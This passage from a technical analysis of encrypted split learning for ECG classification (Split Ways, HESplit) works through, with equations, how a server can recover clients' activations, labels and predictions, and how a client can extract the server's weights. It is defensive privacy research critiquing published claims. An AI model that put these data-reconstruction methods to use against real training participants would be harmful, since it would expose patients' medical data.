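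Kanpak and colleagues instead approximate ReLU with a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial of degree d uses about log₂(d + 1) levels, because each multiplication can at most double the degree. The degree-3 polynomial takes two levels and the linear layer before it takes one, for a total of three. With a 40-bit prime at each end of the modulus and 21-bit primes between them, a ring of 8,192 has room for six levels, enough for two linear layers with their activations. Ten would need 30 levels and a modulus of about 710 bits, which is too long even for a ring of 16,384.

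The approximation is good only within a chosen range. In *PRISM*, Elkhatib, Sekmen and Hasan (2025) fitted degree-4 polynomials to several functions between −7 and 7. The largest error was 0.331 for ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, and 0.067 for Softplus, a smooth function of similar shape. Outside the range, the error grows quickly. At an input of 15, Softplus is almost exactly 15, but their polynomial gives about −6.5.

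To keep inputs in range, Elkhatib and colleagues use batch normalization, which shifts and rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance. These statistics are fixed after training, so the normalization can be folded into the layer's weights without adding computation. During training, they change with every batch, and normalizing with them takes a division and a square root, which are also difficult under encryption. Training several encrypted layers is therefore harder for a server than running a trained network.

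However, their reported accuracy of 94.4% on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of how well deep encrypted networks perform, because they computed the convolutions without encryption and the client decrypted the intermediate values to evaluate the polynomial.

### Convolution and pooling

A convolution is also a linear operation, but it combines neighboring values, which sit in different slots. Take the signal [1, 3, 2, 5, 4] and a kernel with weights 2, 1 and −1. The server makes two rotated copies of the signal, so that each slot lines up with its neighbors, and computes

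2 × [1, 3, 2, 5, 4] + 1 × [3, 2, 5, 4, 1] − 1 × [2, 5, 4, 1, 3] = [3, 3, 5, 13, 6].

The first three numbers are the correct outputs. The last two mix the end of the signal with its beginning, and the server has to clear or ignore them.

CURE does the same for images, with one rotation for each position in the kernel, and packs the weights so that one multiplication serves several output channels. In the heartbeat network, the client's second convolution has 16 input channels and kernels of width 5. Moving it to the server would require 64 rotations, four per input channel, and 640 multiplications if each of the eight output channels had its own ciphertext.

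TenSEAL uses a different method, which is efficient for one convolution but hard to extend to a second. Before encrypting, the client copies the input into overlapping windows, one for each position of the kernel. The server then needs only one multiplication and a few rotations. But a second convolution would need new windows made from the encrypted output, and rearranging slots under encryption is difficult. Pereteanu, Alansary and Passerat-Palmbach encountered this limit when they built a system for encrypted inference (*Split HE*, 2022). In their system, the server runs the first convolution and the last few layers under encryption, and the client runs the 12 to 15 layers in between on decrypted values.

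Max pooling requires comparisons, so encrypted networks generally use the average of each patch instead. In CURE, the server isolates each value in a patch with a mask, rotates it to the first slot and adds the values together. It then divides the sum by the number of values and rotates the average to its place in the output. A patch of p × p values takes p² + 1 rotations, or five for a 2 × 2 patch. These rotations make average pooling take much more computation than it does on unencrypted data.

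### Current systems for deeper networks

Li, Zhang and Au (2026), in *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration*, measured that cost in a much deeper network. They split VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolution layers and three linear layers, between a small client computer and two servers. The client runs the first four convolution layers and encrypts the result, and the servers run the rest on ciphertexts. Average pooling replaces max pooling, and (αz)² + z replaces ReLU, with α learned in training. This function needs only one multiplication of two ciphertexts, and the added z helps gradients pass through the network.

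Each ciphertext holds values from four images, with 4,096 slots per image. Each image has 401,408 activations at the cut, so a group of four needs at least 98 ciphertexts. The actual layout uses 104 to keep neighboring values in convenient positions. On the larger server, convolutions took 65% of the computing time, pooling 34% and the three linear layers 1%. A single linear layer, as in the heartbeat protocols, is thus among the parts of a network that take the least time to compute under encryption.

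Orion, Ebel and colleagues' system, chooses the packing and places the bootstraps automatically. It ran ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, with 351 bootstraps, compared with 8,480 for an earlier system. It also ran an object detector with 139 million parameters. Each convolution uses only one level, even when the kernel skips positions, which would otherwise leave gaps between the useful slots.

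Both systems run already trained networks, and their servers have the weights in plaintext. Orion can therefore arrange the weights in advance and reuse them for every input. In training, the weights change after every batch, so the server would have to encode them again each time. If the weights are encrypted, as in CURE, the server cannot rearrange them freely. Kanpak and colleagues give this as a reason they could not adopt the fast matrix methods of recent systems for running encrypted transformers.

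## One training step, message by message

For each batch, the server computes AW + b on encrypted activations and then updates W, which requires information that depends on the client's data. Split Ways (Khan and colleagues) and its revision, HESplit (Nguyen and colleagues), handle the forward pass in the same way but differ in what the client sends back afterwards.

We can follow the messages using a very small network. The batch has one sample with two features, A = (2, 1), and there are two classes. The server's weights are (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 2) for class 2, and both biases are 1. The correct outputs are therefore Z = (3, 3).

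### The forward pass

At setup, the client and server agree on the training settings, the client sends its public key and evaluation keys, and each side sets the starting weights of its own layers. Then, for every batch, the client sends its encrypted activations A, the server returns its encrypted output Z, and the client decrypts Z to compute the loss.

In the example, the client decrypts the outputs and gets (3, 3), which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.5 each. If class 1 is correct, the cross-entropy loss, which both protocols can use with a softmax, is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The label is (1, 0), with 1 marking the correct class. The output gradient is the probabilities minus the label: G = (0.5 − 1, 0.5 − 0) = (−0.5, 0.5).

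### The backward pass in Split Ways

The client now computes the weight gradient AᵀG, which the server would compute in ordinary split learning. Feature 1 has the value 2, so its row of the gradient is 2 × (−0.5, 0.5) = (−1, 1). Feature 2 has the value 1, so its row is (−0.5, 0.5). In Khan and colleagues' protocol, the client sends both G and AᵀG to the server in plaintext.

The server gets the bias gradient from G and updates its layer by plain gradient descent. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become (1.1, 0.05) for class 1 and (−0.1, 1.95) for class 2, and the biases become 1.05 and 0.95. The same activations would now give outputs of 3.3 and 2.7, so the correct class has the higher output.

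Finally, the server computes GWᵀ and returns it in plaintext. With the old weights, this is (−0.5, 1). The client uses it to compute the gradients for its convolution layers, then updates those layers with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The printed algorithm updates W before computing GWᵀ, whereas standard backpropagation uses the old weights. This should make little difference at the experiments' learning rate of 0.001.

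The client still does a lot of the work. For a batch of four heartbeats, it computes AᵀG with 4 × 256 × 5 = 5,120 multiplications, the same number as for the product AW, which it leaves to the server.

*A More Secure Split* gives the same exchange as four formal messages, each with a timestamp and a signature. Khan and colleagues do encrypt the gradients, but with ordinary public-key encryption, and the server decrypts them on arrival. This hides the gradients from someone listening on the network, but the server still reads them in full. (The printed formula uses the client's public key, presumably by mistake, since the server decrypts with its own secret key in the next step.)

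### Why the client sends gradients in plaintext

Khan and colleagues say they do this because it lets the server keep its parameters in plaintext and stops the multiplicative depth from growing without bound.

If the server instead computed AᵀG from the encrypted A, the updated W would be a ciphertext. From the second batch on, the server would have to multiply two ciphertexts to compute AW and relinearize the result each time.

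The multiplicative depth would also increase from one to two, because forming the weight gradient takes one multiplication and applying the updated weights takes another. Their parameter set with primes of 40, 20 and 20 bits supports only one multiplication.

However, the depth would not have to keep growing with each batch. The client encrypts A afresh every time, so each new weight gradient is only one multiplication deep, and adding it to the earlier ones uses no levels. Noise does build up, because every update adds the error of another ciphertext to W. Ten epochs of about 3,312 batches each would make roughly 33,000 updates.

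Plaintext gradients avoid these problems, but Khan and colleagues concede that "this leads to a privacy leakage of the activation maps". They nevertheless state in their abstract that the privacy of the raw training data is preserved. The concession also appears in their workshop version, but not in the account of the backward pass in *A More Secure Split*.

### The backward pass in HESplit

Nguyen and colleagues designed HESplit to remove this leak. The client sends only G in plaintext. The server computes the bias gradient directly from G, and the weight gradient by multiplying the encrypted A by G. It returns GWᵀ to the client, which uses it without decrypting it.

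The server then encrypts W and subtracts the encrypted weight gradient, so the updated weights are ciphertexts. To stop noise from building up in them, the server has the client refresh them:

1. The server adds a fixed mask, a set of numbers that only it knows, to the encrypted weights and sends them to the client.
2. The client decrypts the masked weights and returns them in plaintext.
3. The server subtracts the mask and uses the weights for the next batch.

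The printed algorithm does this after every batch. The mask is meant to hide the weights from the client, and it hides nothing from the server because the server chose it.

Suppose the mask in the example adds 10 to every weight. The client decrypts (11.1, 10.05) for class 1 and (9.9, 11.95) for class 2, and sends them back. The server subtracts 10 from each number to get its new weights, (1.1, 0.05) and (−0.1, 1.95), in plaintext. It still has the old weights, (1, 0) and (0, 2). Subtracting the new weights from the old ones gives (−0.1, −0.05) and (0.1, 0.05), and dividing by the learning rate of 0.1 gives (−1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5). These are the columns of AᵀG, the matrix that the client was no longer supposed to reveal.

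In general, for a learning rate η,

AᵀG = (W before the update − W after the update) / η.

The server therefore also obtains the weight gradient in HESplit, though less precisely than in Split Ways, because CKKS is approximate and dividing by a learning rate of 0.001 makes any error in the returned weights a thousand times larger.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that HESplit resolves the leak because the client sends only G in the backward pass, but in their description the client returns the weights too. Their conference slides label the old flow as leaking the activations and the new one "No Privacy leakage", but the diagram of the new flow also leaves out the weight refresh.

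The client could instead re-encrypt the refreshed weights before returning them. The server could not then read W, but it would have to multiply ciphertexts in every forward pass. Kanpak and colleagues take this approach in CURE.

### The server's view

This table lists every message in both protocols and what the server holds between messages. "Plaintext" means the recipient can read the message, even if the connection is encrypted.

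| Message or value | Direction | Split Ways | HESplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings | Shared at setup | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Public key and evaluation keys | Client to server, at setup | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Activation map A | Client to server | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Outputs Z | Server to client | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Output gradient G | Client to server | Plaintext | Plaintext |
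| Weight gradient AᵀG | Client to server | Plaintext | Not sent; the server computes it encrypted |
| Gradient at the cut, GWᵀ | Server to client | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Updated W plus mask | Server to client | Not sent | Encrypted |
| Updated W plus mask | Client to server | Not sent | Plaintext |
| W and b at the start of each batch | Held by the server | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| AᵀG in readable form | Known to the server after each batch | Yes, received directly | Yes, approximately, from the change in W |

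In both protocols, the server can read G, AᵀG, W and b for each batch, and it holds A and Z as ciphertexts. In the heartbeat example, the HESplit client sends 1,280 masked weights instead of the 1,280 entries of the weight gradient.

*Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) later criticized HESplit for running its classification layer on the server, claiming that this discloses the model's final prediction. However, the server computes the final outputs only as ciphertexts, so it cannot read the prediction from Z. The readable message that depends on the prediction is G, which also depends on the label.

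### What the client learns about the server's layer

Split learning is also supposed to hide the server's part of the network from the client. In Nguyen and colleagues' threat model, both sides follow the protocol, but the client tries to learn the server's weights and biases. The mask in HESplit is meant to prevent this. However, the client knows A and decrypts Z, and a linear layer is easy to work out from its inputs and outputs.

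In the small example, suppose the client has three samples, (2, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 2), and the server processes them all with the original weights. The outputs for class 1 are 3, 4 and 3. Raising feature 1 by 1 raises the output by 1, so its weight is 1. Raising feature 2 by 1 doesn't change the output, so its weight is 0. The bias is then 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. These three samples are enough because there are only three unknowns, two weights and one bias.

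For a heartbeat, each class has 256 weights and one bias, or 257 unknowns. Each sample gives one equation for every class. Let Ã be the activation map with an extra column of ones, and let V be W with b added as an extra row. Then

Z = ÃV.

With 257 samples, Ã is a 257 × 257 matrix. If its rows are linearly independent, it has an inverse, and the client can compute

V = Ã⁻¹Z,

which contains all 1,285 parameters of the server's layer.

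A batch has only four samples, and W changes after each one, but the client can correct for this. It knows A, G and the learning rate η, so it can calculate every update that the server makes. After t batches,

Wₜ = W₀ − η(A₀ᵀG₀ + A₁ᵀG₁ + … + Aₜ₋₁ᵀGₜ₋₁),

and the biases follow the same pattern. The client can therefore convert each Z into the outputs that the starting weights would have given, and combine samples from different batches. At four samples per batch, 65 batches give 260 equations per class, which is about 2% of the first epoch.

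Real activations may not be independent enough for exactly 257 samples to work. Each heartbeat has only 128 numbers, so if the client's layers were linear and fixed, Ã could have at most 129 independent rows, however many heartbeats the client used. Leaky ReLU and max pooling remove that limit, but some rows may still be almost dependent, which would magnify the small errors in the decrypted outputs. The client can compensate by fitting V to more of its 13,245 samples. If some combinations of features never occur in its data, it cannot learn how the server's layer treats them, but it doesn't need to know this to classify similar heartbeats.

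The client has an even quicker method if it only wants to reproduce the predictions, because the server returns GWᵀ in plaintext. Each row of G sums to zero, since the probabilities and the label both sum to one, so GWᵀ depends only on the differences between the classes' weights. In the example, G is (−0.5, 0.5), so GWᵀ, which is (−0.5, 1), is half the difference between the class 2 and class 1 weights. The client doubles it to get (−1, 2), which matches (0, 2) − (1, 0).

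With five classes, the client needs four independent rows of G to find all the differences. One batch has four rows, which can be enough unless some are nearly dependent, as they would be if two heartbeats had the same label and similar predictions. In that case the client can add rows from the next batch. After finding these differences, the client can get the differences between the biases from Z. Adding the same number to every output does not change the softmax, so both sets of differences together are enough to compute the same probabilities as the full network.

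The mask in HESplit does not prevent either calculation, because neither uses the masked weights. Once the client has found W, it can subtract W from the masked weights to get the mask. The mask is fixed, so the client can use it to recover W from then on. A new mask for every batch would not help much, because the client can already calculate each update.

To compare split and local training fairly, Khan and colleagues started the client and server in their experiments from the corresponding parts of one saved set of weights. A client with the whole set would know W₀ and could follow every later change without solving any equations.

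None of this exposes the client's data, but a client that knows W and b can classify new heartbeats without the server. That matters if the server supplies a layer it has already trained or plans to charge for predictions, though it may not if the server only rents out computing power.

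## How the weight gradient gives the activations back

In Split Ways, the server has the activation map A only as ciphertexts, but it receives the output gradient G and the weight gradient AᵀG in plaintext. For small batches, the server can recover A from those two matrices by solving a few linear equations, without using the ciphertexts. Nguyen and colleagues designed HESplit to prevent this, but its weight refresh gives the server a noisy copy of the same weight gradient.

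### A batch of one

Suppose a batch has one sample with three features, A = (2, −1, 0.5), and there are three classes. The output gradient is G = (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1). Each row of AᵀG is one feature multiplied by G:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | −1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Feature 2 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Feature 3 | −0.4 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The server knows this table and G. It divides the first column by −0.8 and gets (2, −1, 0.5), which is A. Dividing the second column by 0.7 or the third by 0.1 gives the same answer.

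Keeping G secret would not help much in this case. Every column of the weight gradient is a multiple of A, so the server would still have the activations up to a scale factor, which is enough to show the shape of a heartbeat.

### A batch of two

With two samples, each entry of the weight gradient mixes both of them. Let the rows of G be (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.5, 0.2), and let the samples have two features each, (2, −1) and (1, 3). Feature 1 is 2 in the first sample and 1 in the second, so its row of AᵀG is

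2 × (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1) + 1 × (0.3, −0.5, 0.2) = (−1.3, 0.9, 0.4).

The same calculation for feature 2 gives (1.7, −2.2, 0.5).

The server doesn't know the two values of feature 1, so it calls them x and y. The three classes give three equations:

- −0.8x + 0.3y = −1.3
- 0.7x − 0.5y = 0.9
- 0.1x + 0.2y = 0.4

The third equation gives x = 4 − 2y. Substituting this into the first gives 1.9y = 1.9, so y = 1 and x = 2. For feature 2, the third equation gives x = 5 − 2y and the first becomes 1.9y = 5.7, so y = 3 and x = −1. With these values, the server has both samples.

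All the features can be solved at once with

A = (GGᵀ)⁻¹G(AᵀG)ᵀ.

This works because (AᵀG)ᵀ equals GᵀA. Multiplying that on the left by G gives GGᵀA, and multiplying on the left by (GGᵀ)⁻¹ then gives A. The inverse exists whenever the rows of G are linearly independent. The matrix (GGᵀ)⁻¹G is the pseudo-inverse of Gᵀ, which standard numerical libraries can compute.

For a batch of four heartbeats, the server multiplies a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 256 matrix. That takes 5,120 multiplications, as many as an unencrypted forward pass. After one epoch, the server has the activations of every heartbeat in the training set and can use any attack that works on unencrypted activations.

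Sending more features per sample does not protect the activations, because each feature has its own small set of equations. Khan and colleagues' network for PTB-XL, the second ECG dataset, sends 2,000 activations per recording, and the server could recover them just as easily.

Nguyen and colleagues described the leak in August 2023. Two papers from the following month still have the client send both gradients: *A More Secure Split*, by Khan and colleagues, and a study of PTB-XL by Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Love or Hate?*

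### The limit on batch size

Each row of G sums to zero, so the last column is minus the sum of the others. The rank of G is therefore at most m − 1, where m is the number of classes.

For each feature, the server thus has at most m − 1 independent equations in n unknowns, where n is the batch size. Five classes give four equations, just enough for a batch of four, which is the default size in both Split Ways and HESplit.

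If two heartbeats have identical rows in G, however, the server learns only the sum of their activations. If the network assigns probability 1 to a heartbeat's correct class, that heartbeat's row is zero, so its activations do not appear in the weight gradient.

Exact coincidences of this kind should be rare, and near-coincidences only make the recovered activations less precise. In Split Ways the gradients are floating-point numbers, typically with about seven significant digits. If a heartbeat's correct class has a probability of 0.999, the entries in its row are about 0.001 or less. The server might then lose three or four digits of precision, but it still has enough to draw the activations.

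With a larger batch, the server has too few equations to solve for the activations. If a third sample is added to the example, with the output gradient (−0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and a value of 6 for feature 1, its row of G is the sum of the other two. If x, y and z are the three samples' values for feature 1, the server can work out only that x + z = 8 and y + z = 7. The true values, (2, 1, 6), fit these equations, but so do (8, 7, 0).

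The pseudo-inverse gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares, here (3, 2, 5), where each value is off by one. A server that knows the client uses leaky ReLU can also rule out solutions with large negative activations, which in this example restricts z to roughly 0 to 7.

The next table shows what the pseudo-inverse recovers with five classes. The last column is the average share of the activations' squared size that the pseudo-inverse keeps, assuming the combinations the server knows have no special relationship to the activations.

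| Batch size | Unknowns per feature | Independent equations | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 64 | 64 | 4 | 6% |

Larger batches therefore make individual heartbeats much harder to recover, although the server still gets four weighted sums of the activations for every batch. Larger batches may also reduce accuracy. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of HESplit, accuracy fell from 83.49% with batches of four to 62.08% with batches of 64. They attribute the drop to accumulated encryption noise.

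### The reconstruction experiment

Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated the leak on the heartbeat network, using the code from Split Ways. In their attack, the server tells the client to use batches of five, so that G is a 5 × 5 matrix, and then multiplies the weight gradient by the inverse of G.

A reconstructed activation map looked very similar to the true one when the two were plotted side by side. When the reconstruction was split into one 32-number piece per channel, the fourth, fifth and seventh pieces closely resembled the client's original heartbeat. The reconstruction didn't necessarily fail in the other channels, since only some of the true channels look like the input.

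However, a 5 × 5 output gradient has rank four at most, so in exact arithmetic it has no inverse, though a computer may still return one because of rounding. In the three-sample example, the server knows x + z and y + z, and needs one more combination, such as x + y − z, whose true value is −3. In exact arithmetic, the remaining equation is 0 = 0. In floating-point arithmetic, both sides may be tiny rounding errors, and an ordinary matrix inverse divides one by the other. If the result happened to be 3, the server would get (4, 3, 4) instead of (2, 1, 6). The pseudo-inverse sets the missing combination to zero, which gives (3, 2, 5).

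For five heartbeats, let u be a list of five numbers, scaled to length one, for which uᵀG = 0. If G has rank four, the pseudo-inverse returns

Â = A − u(uᵀA).

Here uᵀA is a list of 256 numbers, the one combination of the five activation maps that the server cannot learn. Each reconstructed map is the true map minus some multiple of that list. With an ordinary inverse, the error has the same form, but rounding noise replaces the missing list.

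The error can be very uneven across the five heartbeats. If the network is almost certain about one of them, nearly all of the error falls on that heartbeat and the other four are recovered almost exactly. If two heartbeats have almost the same row in G, the pseudo-inverse returns roughly their average for both and recovers the other three accurately.

Nguyen and colleagues' plots are therefore compatible with a singular G. Heartbeats also resemble one another, so even a mixture of several could look like one. The plots come with no numerical measure of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the similarity comes from correct recovery. The algebra is stronger evidence for the leak than the experiment is.

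The server also did not need to change the batch size or any other setting. At the default batch size of four, a semi-honest server can compute the pseudo-inverse, which generally recovers the activations exactly.

Nguyen and colleagues expect the leak to become more evident at higher accuracy, such as 99% instead of 88%. The activations might look more like the heartbeats, but a more accurate network usually has smaller output gradients, so the server would have fewer accurate digits to work with.

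### Recovering the weight gradient in HESplit

In HESplit, the server can get AᵀG by dividing the change in its weights after each refresh by the learning rate η. It also has G, so it can apply the same formula for A. This is an inference from the published algorithm, and how well it works depends on the precision of the returned weights.

An error of δ in a returned weight becomes an error of δ/η in the corresponding entry of the weight gradient. In the first example, A = (2, −1, 0.5) and the first entry of G is −0.8. At HESplit's learning rate of η = 0.001, the three weights for class 1 change by 0.0016, −0.0008 and 0.0004. An error of 0.0001 in a returned weight becomes an error of 0.1 in the gradient and, after dividing by 0.8, an error of 0.125 in the activation. The server could still recognize the activations. With an error of 0.001 in the weight, the activation would be off by 1.25,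 and this one column would be nearly useless.

### How large the encryption noise is

The parameters allow a rough estimate. HESplit's smaller parameter set has a ring size of 8,192 and a scale of 2²¹. When the server rescales a ciphertext (u, v), it rounds the coefficients of both polynomials to whole numbers. Decryption multiplies u by the secret key, which adds up thousands of these rounding errors:

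1. A rounding error between −0.5 and 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.29. About two-thirds of the 8,192 coefficients of the secret are 1 or −1, so roughly 5,460 such errors are added or subtracted. The total has a standard deviation of about 0.29 × √5,460, or 21.
2. The number in a slot depends on all 8,192 coefficients, which raises the error to about 21 × √4,096, or 1,340.
3. Dividing by the scale, about 2.1 million, gives an error of roughly 0.0006 in each slot.

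Encrypting the old weights adds at least a similar error, so the total is probably around 0.001 per weight. At a learning rate of 0.001, this causes an error of about 1 in each entry of the weight gradient. If the activations are around 1 in size, the true entries are unlikely to be much larger than this error. The server would then get a very noisy estimate of the activations from a single batch, and the noise would hide the activations of heartbeats that the network classifies confidently.

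This is weak protection, because the same noise disturbs the training. The server's weights change by the true update plus the error, so the update has the same relative error as the gradient the server recovers. Training can still work because many of the errors cancel out over thousands of batches. Differential privacy also relies on training tolerating noise, but it sets the amount of noise to meet a stated guarantee, whereas in HESplit the amount is a side effect of the encryption parameters.

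A larger scale would reduce the error in the weight gradient. One of Khan and colleagues' parameter sets uses a scale of 2⁴⁰, about half a million times larger. With that scale and the same ring size, the error would fall from about 1 to about 0.000002, and the server could recover the activations almost as well as in Split Ways. Increasing the scale to make HESplit's training more accurate would therefore also make the leak worse.

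The learning rate matters in the same way. A rate of 0.01 instead of 0.001 would make the weight changes ten times larger without adding to the rounding error. In HESplit, the client receives the learning rate from the server. The printed update formula leaves the rate out, probably by mistake, since the rate listed for the experiments is 0.001. If the rate were 1, as the formula implies, an error of 0.001 in the weights would hardly matter.

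The server might also reduce the noise by averaging, since it sees each heartbeat once per epoch for ten epochs. If it could match the repeats of each heartbeat, and the client's layers had stopped changing much, averaging all ten could cut the error to about a third. If the layers kept changing, fewer of the repeats would be useful.

### Refreshing the weights less often

Nguyen and colleagues' text differs from their algorithm on how often the refresh happens. It describes noise building up over "several" forward and backward passes, which suggests that the server could wait a few batches. If it refreshes the weights after every k batches, it learns only the sum of their weight gradients:

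(W before − W after) / η = A₁ᵀG₁ + A₂ᵀG₂ + … + AₖᵀGₖ.

This sum equals the weight gradient of one batch of kn samples, so the rank limit applies to the whole group. With five classes and batches of four, refreshing after every second batch gives four equations in eight unknowns for each feature. By the earlier estimate, the pseudo-inverse would keep about half of the activations' squared size, even without encryption noise. Refreshing after every tenth batch would leave 40 unknowns and reduce the share to 10%.

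Waiting longer between refreshes therefore helps the client, but it slows the computation because the server has to work with encrypted weights in the meantime. The gradient the server returns to the client would be encrypted too.

### Sending something other than weights

All of this assumes that the server follows the protocol. A server that deviates has a simpler attack, because the client decrypts whatever the server sends during the refresh. Instead of its masked weights, the server could send the encrypted activations with a mask added. The client would return the masked activations in plaintext, and the server would subtract the mask to recover the activations.

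A batch of four heartbeats has 1,024 activations, which would fit in a message meant for 1,280 weights if the server arranged them in the expected format. The learning rate and the rank of G would no longer matter. The remaining error would be about the size of the encryption noise, roughly 0.001 per activation, which is small enough to show the heartbeat clearly.

The mask would make this substitution hard to notice, since the client expects numbers it cannot interpret. A client that had worked out the server's weights and fixed mask could predict the correct message and detect the substitution, but HESplit does not include such a check. HESplit does not claim to prevent this attack, because its threat model assumes a semi-honest server. That threat model does cover recovering the activations from weight differences, because the server only subtracts numbers that the protocol gives it.

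### The code and later work

Nguyen and colleagues released their code, which would allow a direct test. The project's README, reproduced on the *HESplitNet* page of the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, has instructions for starting the client and server as separate programs but does not describe the weight refresh. The implementation could differ from the printed algorithm, for example by refreshing less often. To check, someone could record the server's weights before and after each refresh, compute A from the differences and compare it with the client's true activations.

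Khan and Michalas, who both worked on the two protocols, acknowledge in a 2025 survey that the server can infer information from the gradients in Split Ways. They write that HESplit "enhances security" and that the single server layer remains a limitation, but they do not discuss the weight refresh. Their comparison table places both protocols in a group rated "High" for privacy, which they define as having formal privacy guarantees.

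## What the output gradient reveals by itself

Even if the server never learns the weight gradient AᵀG and sees only the output gradient G in plaintext, it can read the label of every sample in the batch and then use the labels to work out the network's predictions.

### Reading the label from the signs

The softmax turns the outputs z₁ to zₘ into probabilities p₁ to pₘ. If t is the true class, the cross-entropy loss for one sample is

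−ln pₜ = −zₜ + ln(e^z₁ + … + e^zₘ).

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to zₖ is pₖ. The term −zₜ adds −1 only for the true class. Each row of G is therefore the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Software usually averages the loss over the batch, which divides every row by the batch size n.

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the entry for the true class is negative and all the others are positive. Suppose the network gives a heartbeat the probabilities (0.6, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25, 0.05), and the true class is the fourth. Its row of G, before any division by n, is

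(0.6, 0.05, 0.05, −0.75, 0.05).

The server looks for the negative entry in the gradient and finds it at class 4, the true label, even though the network wrongly predicted class 1. The method works from the first batch, before the network has learned anything. It also requires no knowledge of the model's internals, which *LADSG* (2025) notes is true of such attacks in general.

The server learns each heartbeat's class number but not the class name. It may be able to guess the name from how common each class is, or from the usual order of the classes in a public dataset. It also doesn't learn which patient a heartbeat came from, unless the order of the batches reveals it. But after one epoch it has a class number for all 13,245 training heartbeats, so it knows the exact mix of classes in the hospital's data.

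### The claim that labels stay private

In Nguyen and colleagues' U-shaped split, the client never sends a label by itself, but the gradient G that it sends contains one. Nguyen and colleagues say that the client shares neither its input data nor its labels, and that the server does not know the model's output.

In their 2025 survey, Khan and Michalas accept that the U-shaped split has this weakness, because the gradients depend on the difference between predicted and actual labels. Right after discussing HESplit, they add that even with homomorphic encryption, gradient inversion attacks "can still reveal private labels with high accuracy". They do not give an accuracy figure or mention the sign rule, which makes inversion unnecessary for these protocols. Shabbir and colleagues also conclude that the U-shaped split gives too little protection, since every variant still exchanges activations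 or gradients.

### Measured attacks

Most of the evidence comes from harder settings, where the attacker cannot read the label from the gradient's sign. In *Gradient Mirage*, Miao, Mao and colleagues (2026) attacked a U-shaped split of three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. The client kept the first six and last five decoder layers, and the server ran the layers in between. In this task the label at each position is the next token, so recovering the labels means recovering the text.

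The server received the gradient from the client's last layers. It guessed a sequence of labels, computed the gradient that this guess would produce in the published version of those layers, and adjusted the guess until the two gradients matched. It repeated the attack every 50 steps during 600 steps of fine-tuning, although its published copy of the layers was by then out of date. Without a defence, the recovered text scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on ROUGE-L for every combination of the three models and three datasets. ROUGE-L measures overlap and is 1 for identical sequences.

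Batching did not protect the samples, because the gradient at the cut has a separate part for each one, as G does. The server had the advantage of knowing the plaintext activations entering the client's last layers. In the encrypted heartbeat protocols, it has the corresponding values, Z, only as ciphertexts, but it doesn't need them because only a softmax follows the cut.

The closest match is in vertical federated learning, where several parties hold different features of the same samples and one party holds the labels. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that if the label holder applies only a softmax to the combined outputs, the sign rule recovers labels with up to 100% accuracy.

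### From the label to the outputs

Once the server knows the label, it can add the label back to the row of G, after multiplying the row by n if necessary. In the example, adding 1 to the fourth entry restores the probabilities (0.6, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25, 0.05). The server now knows that the network classified this heartbeat as class 1 and gave the correct class a probability of only 25%.

It can go one step further, because the logarithm undoes the exponential in the softmax:

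zⱼ − zₖ = ln pⱼ − ln pₖ.

In the example, subtracting the class 5 output from each output gives ln 12 = 2.48 for class 1, ln 5 = 1.61 for class 4, and 0 for the rest. The server therefore knows that Z is (c + 2.48, c, c, c + 1.61, c) for some number c. It cannot find c, because adding the same number to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged. For each heartbeat, encrypting the five numbers in Z hides only c.

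### Four equations for 256 activations

If the server also knows its weights and biases, these differences tell it something about the activations. Let a be the activations of one heartbeat and wⱼ the column of W for class j. Then

zⱼ − z₅ = a · (wⱼ − w₅) + bⱼ − b₅

for j from 1 to 4. Everything here is known to the server except a. It gets four linear equations in 256 unknowns for each heartbeat in each epoch.

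Four equations are far too few to solve for the 256 activations. If the four combinations have no special relationship to a, the best linear guess recovers on average 4/256, or 1.6%, of the activations' squared size. Ten epochs would give at most 40 equations, and fewer useful ones if the client's layers kept changing. But trained weights pick out whatever separates the classes, so the server can learn more from the four numbers about how typical a heartbeat is of its class than about its shape.

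Prior knowledge can make up for missing equations. Suppose a sample has two features and the server knows only that they add up to 6. Many pairs fit, but if the second feature is always about twice the first in public data, the features must be about 2 and 4. Heartbeats of one class resemble each other, and the server knows the class. If heartbeats in a class differed from the class average in only four main ways, four equations might be enough.

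The server's public heartbeats are raw signals, and it doesn't know how the client's layers would transform them. In the imitation attack of Zhu and colleagues, the server learned this by comparing its imitation with the client's plaintext activations. Here it would have only four numbers per heartbeat to compare. It seems the server could produce a plausible heartbeat of the right class, but not an accurate copy of one patient's trace.

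Testing whether a known ECG is in the training set is easier than reconstructing an unknown one. A server that has a collection of ECGs and a copy of the client's layers can compute the four differences for each ECG and compare them with those from G. A server with the full set of saved starting weights from Khan and colleagues' experiments could run this test on the first batch, limited only by encryption noise. The test would be less reliable on later batches because the client's layers change during training.

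### A server that chooses its weights

A malicious server can choose the four combinations it learns, whereas a semi-honest one is limited to those that training produces. For example, it can set its weights so that outputs 1 to 4 equal features 1 to 4 and output 5 is always zero. The differences zⱼ − z₅ are then the first four activations. The client decrypts these outputs, computes its loss and returns G, from which the server recovers four activations for every heartbeat in the batch.

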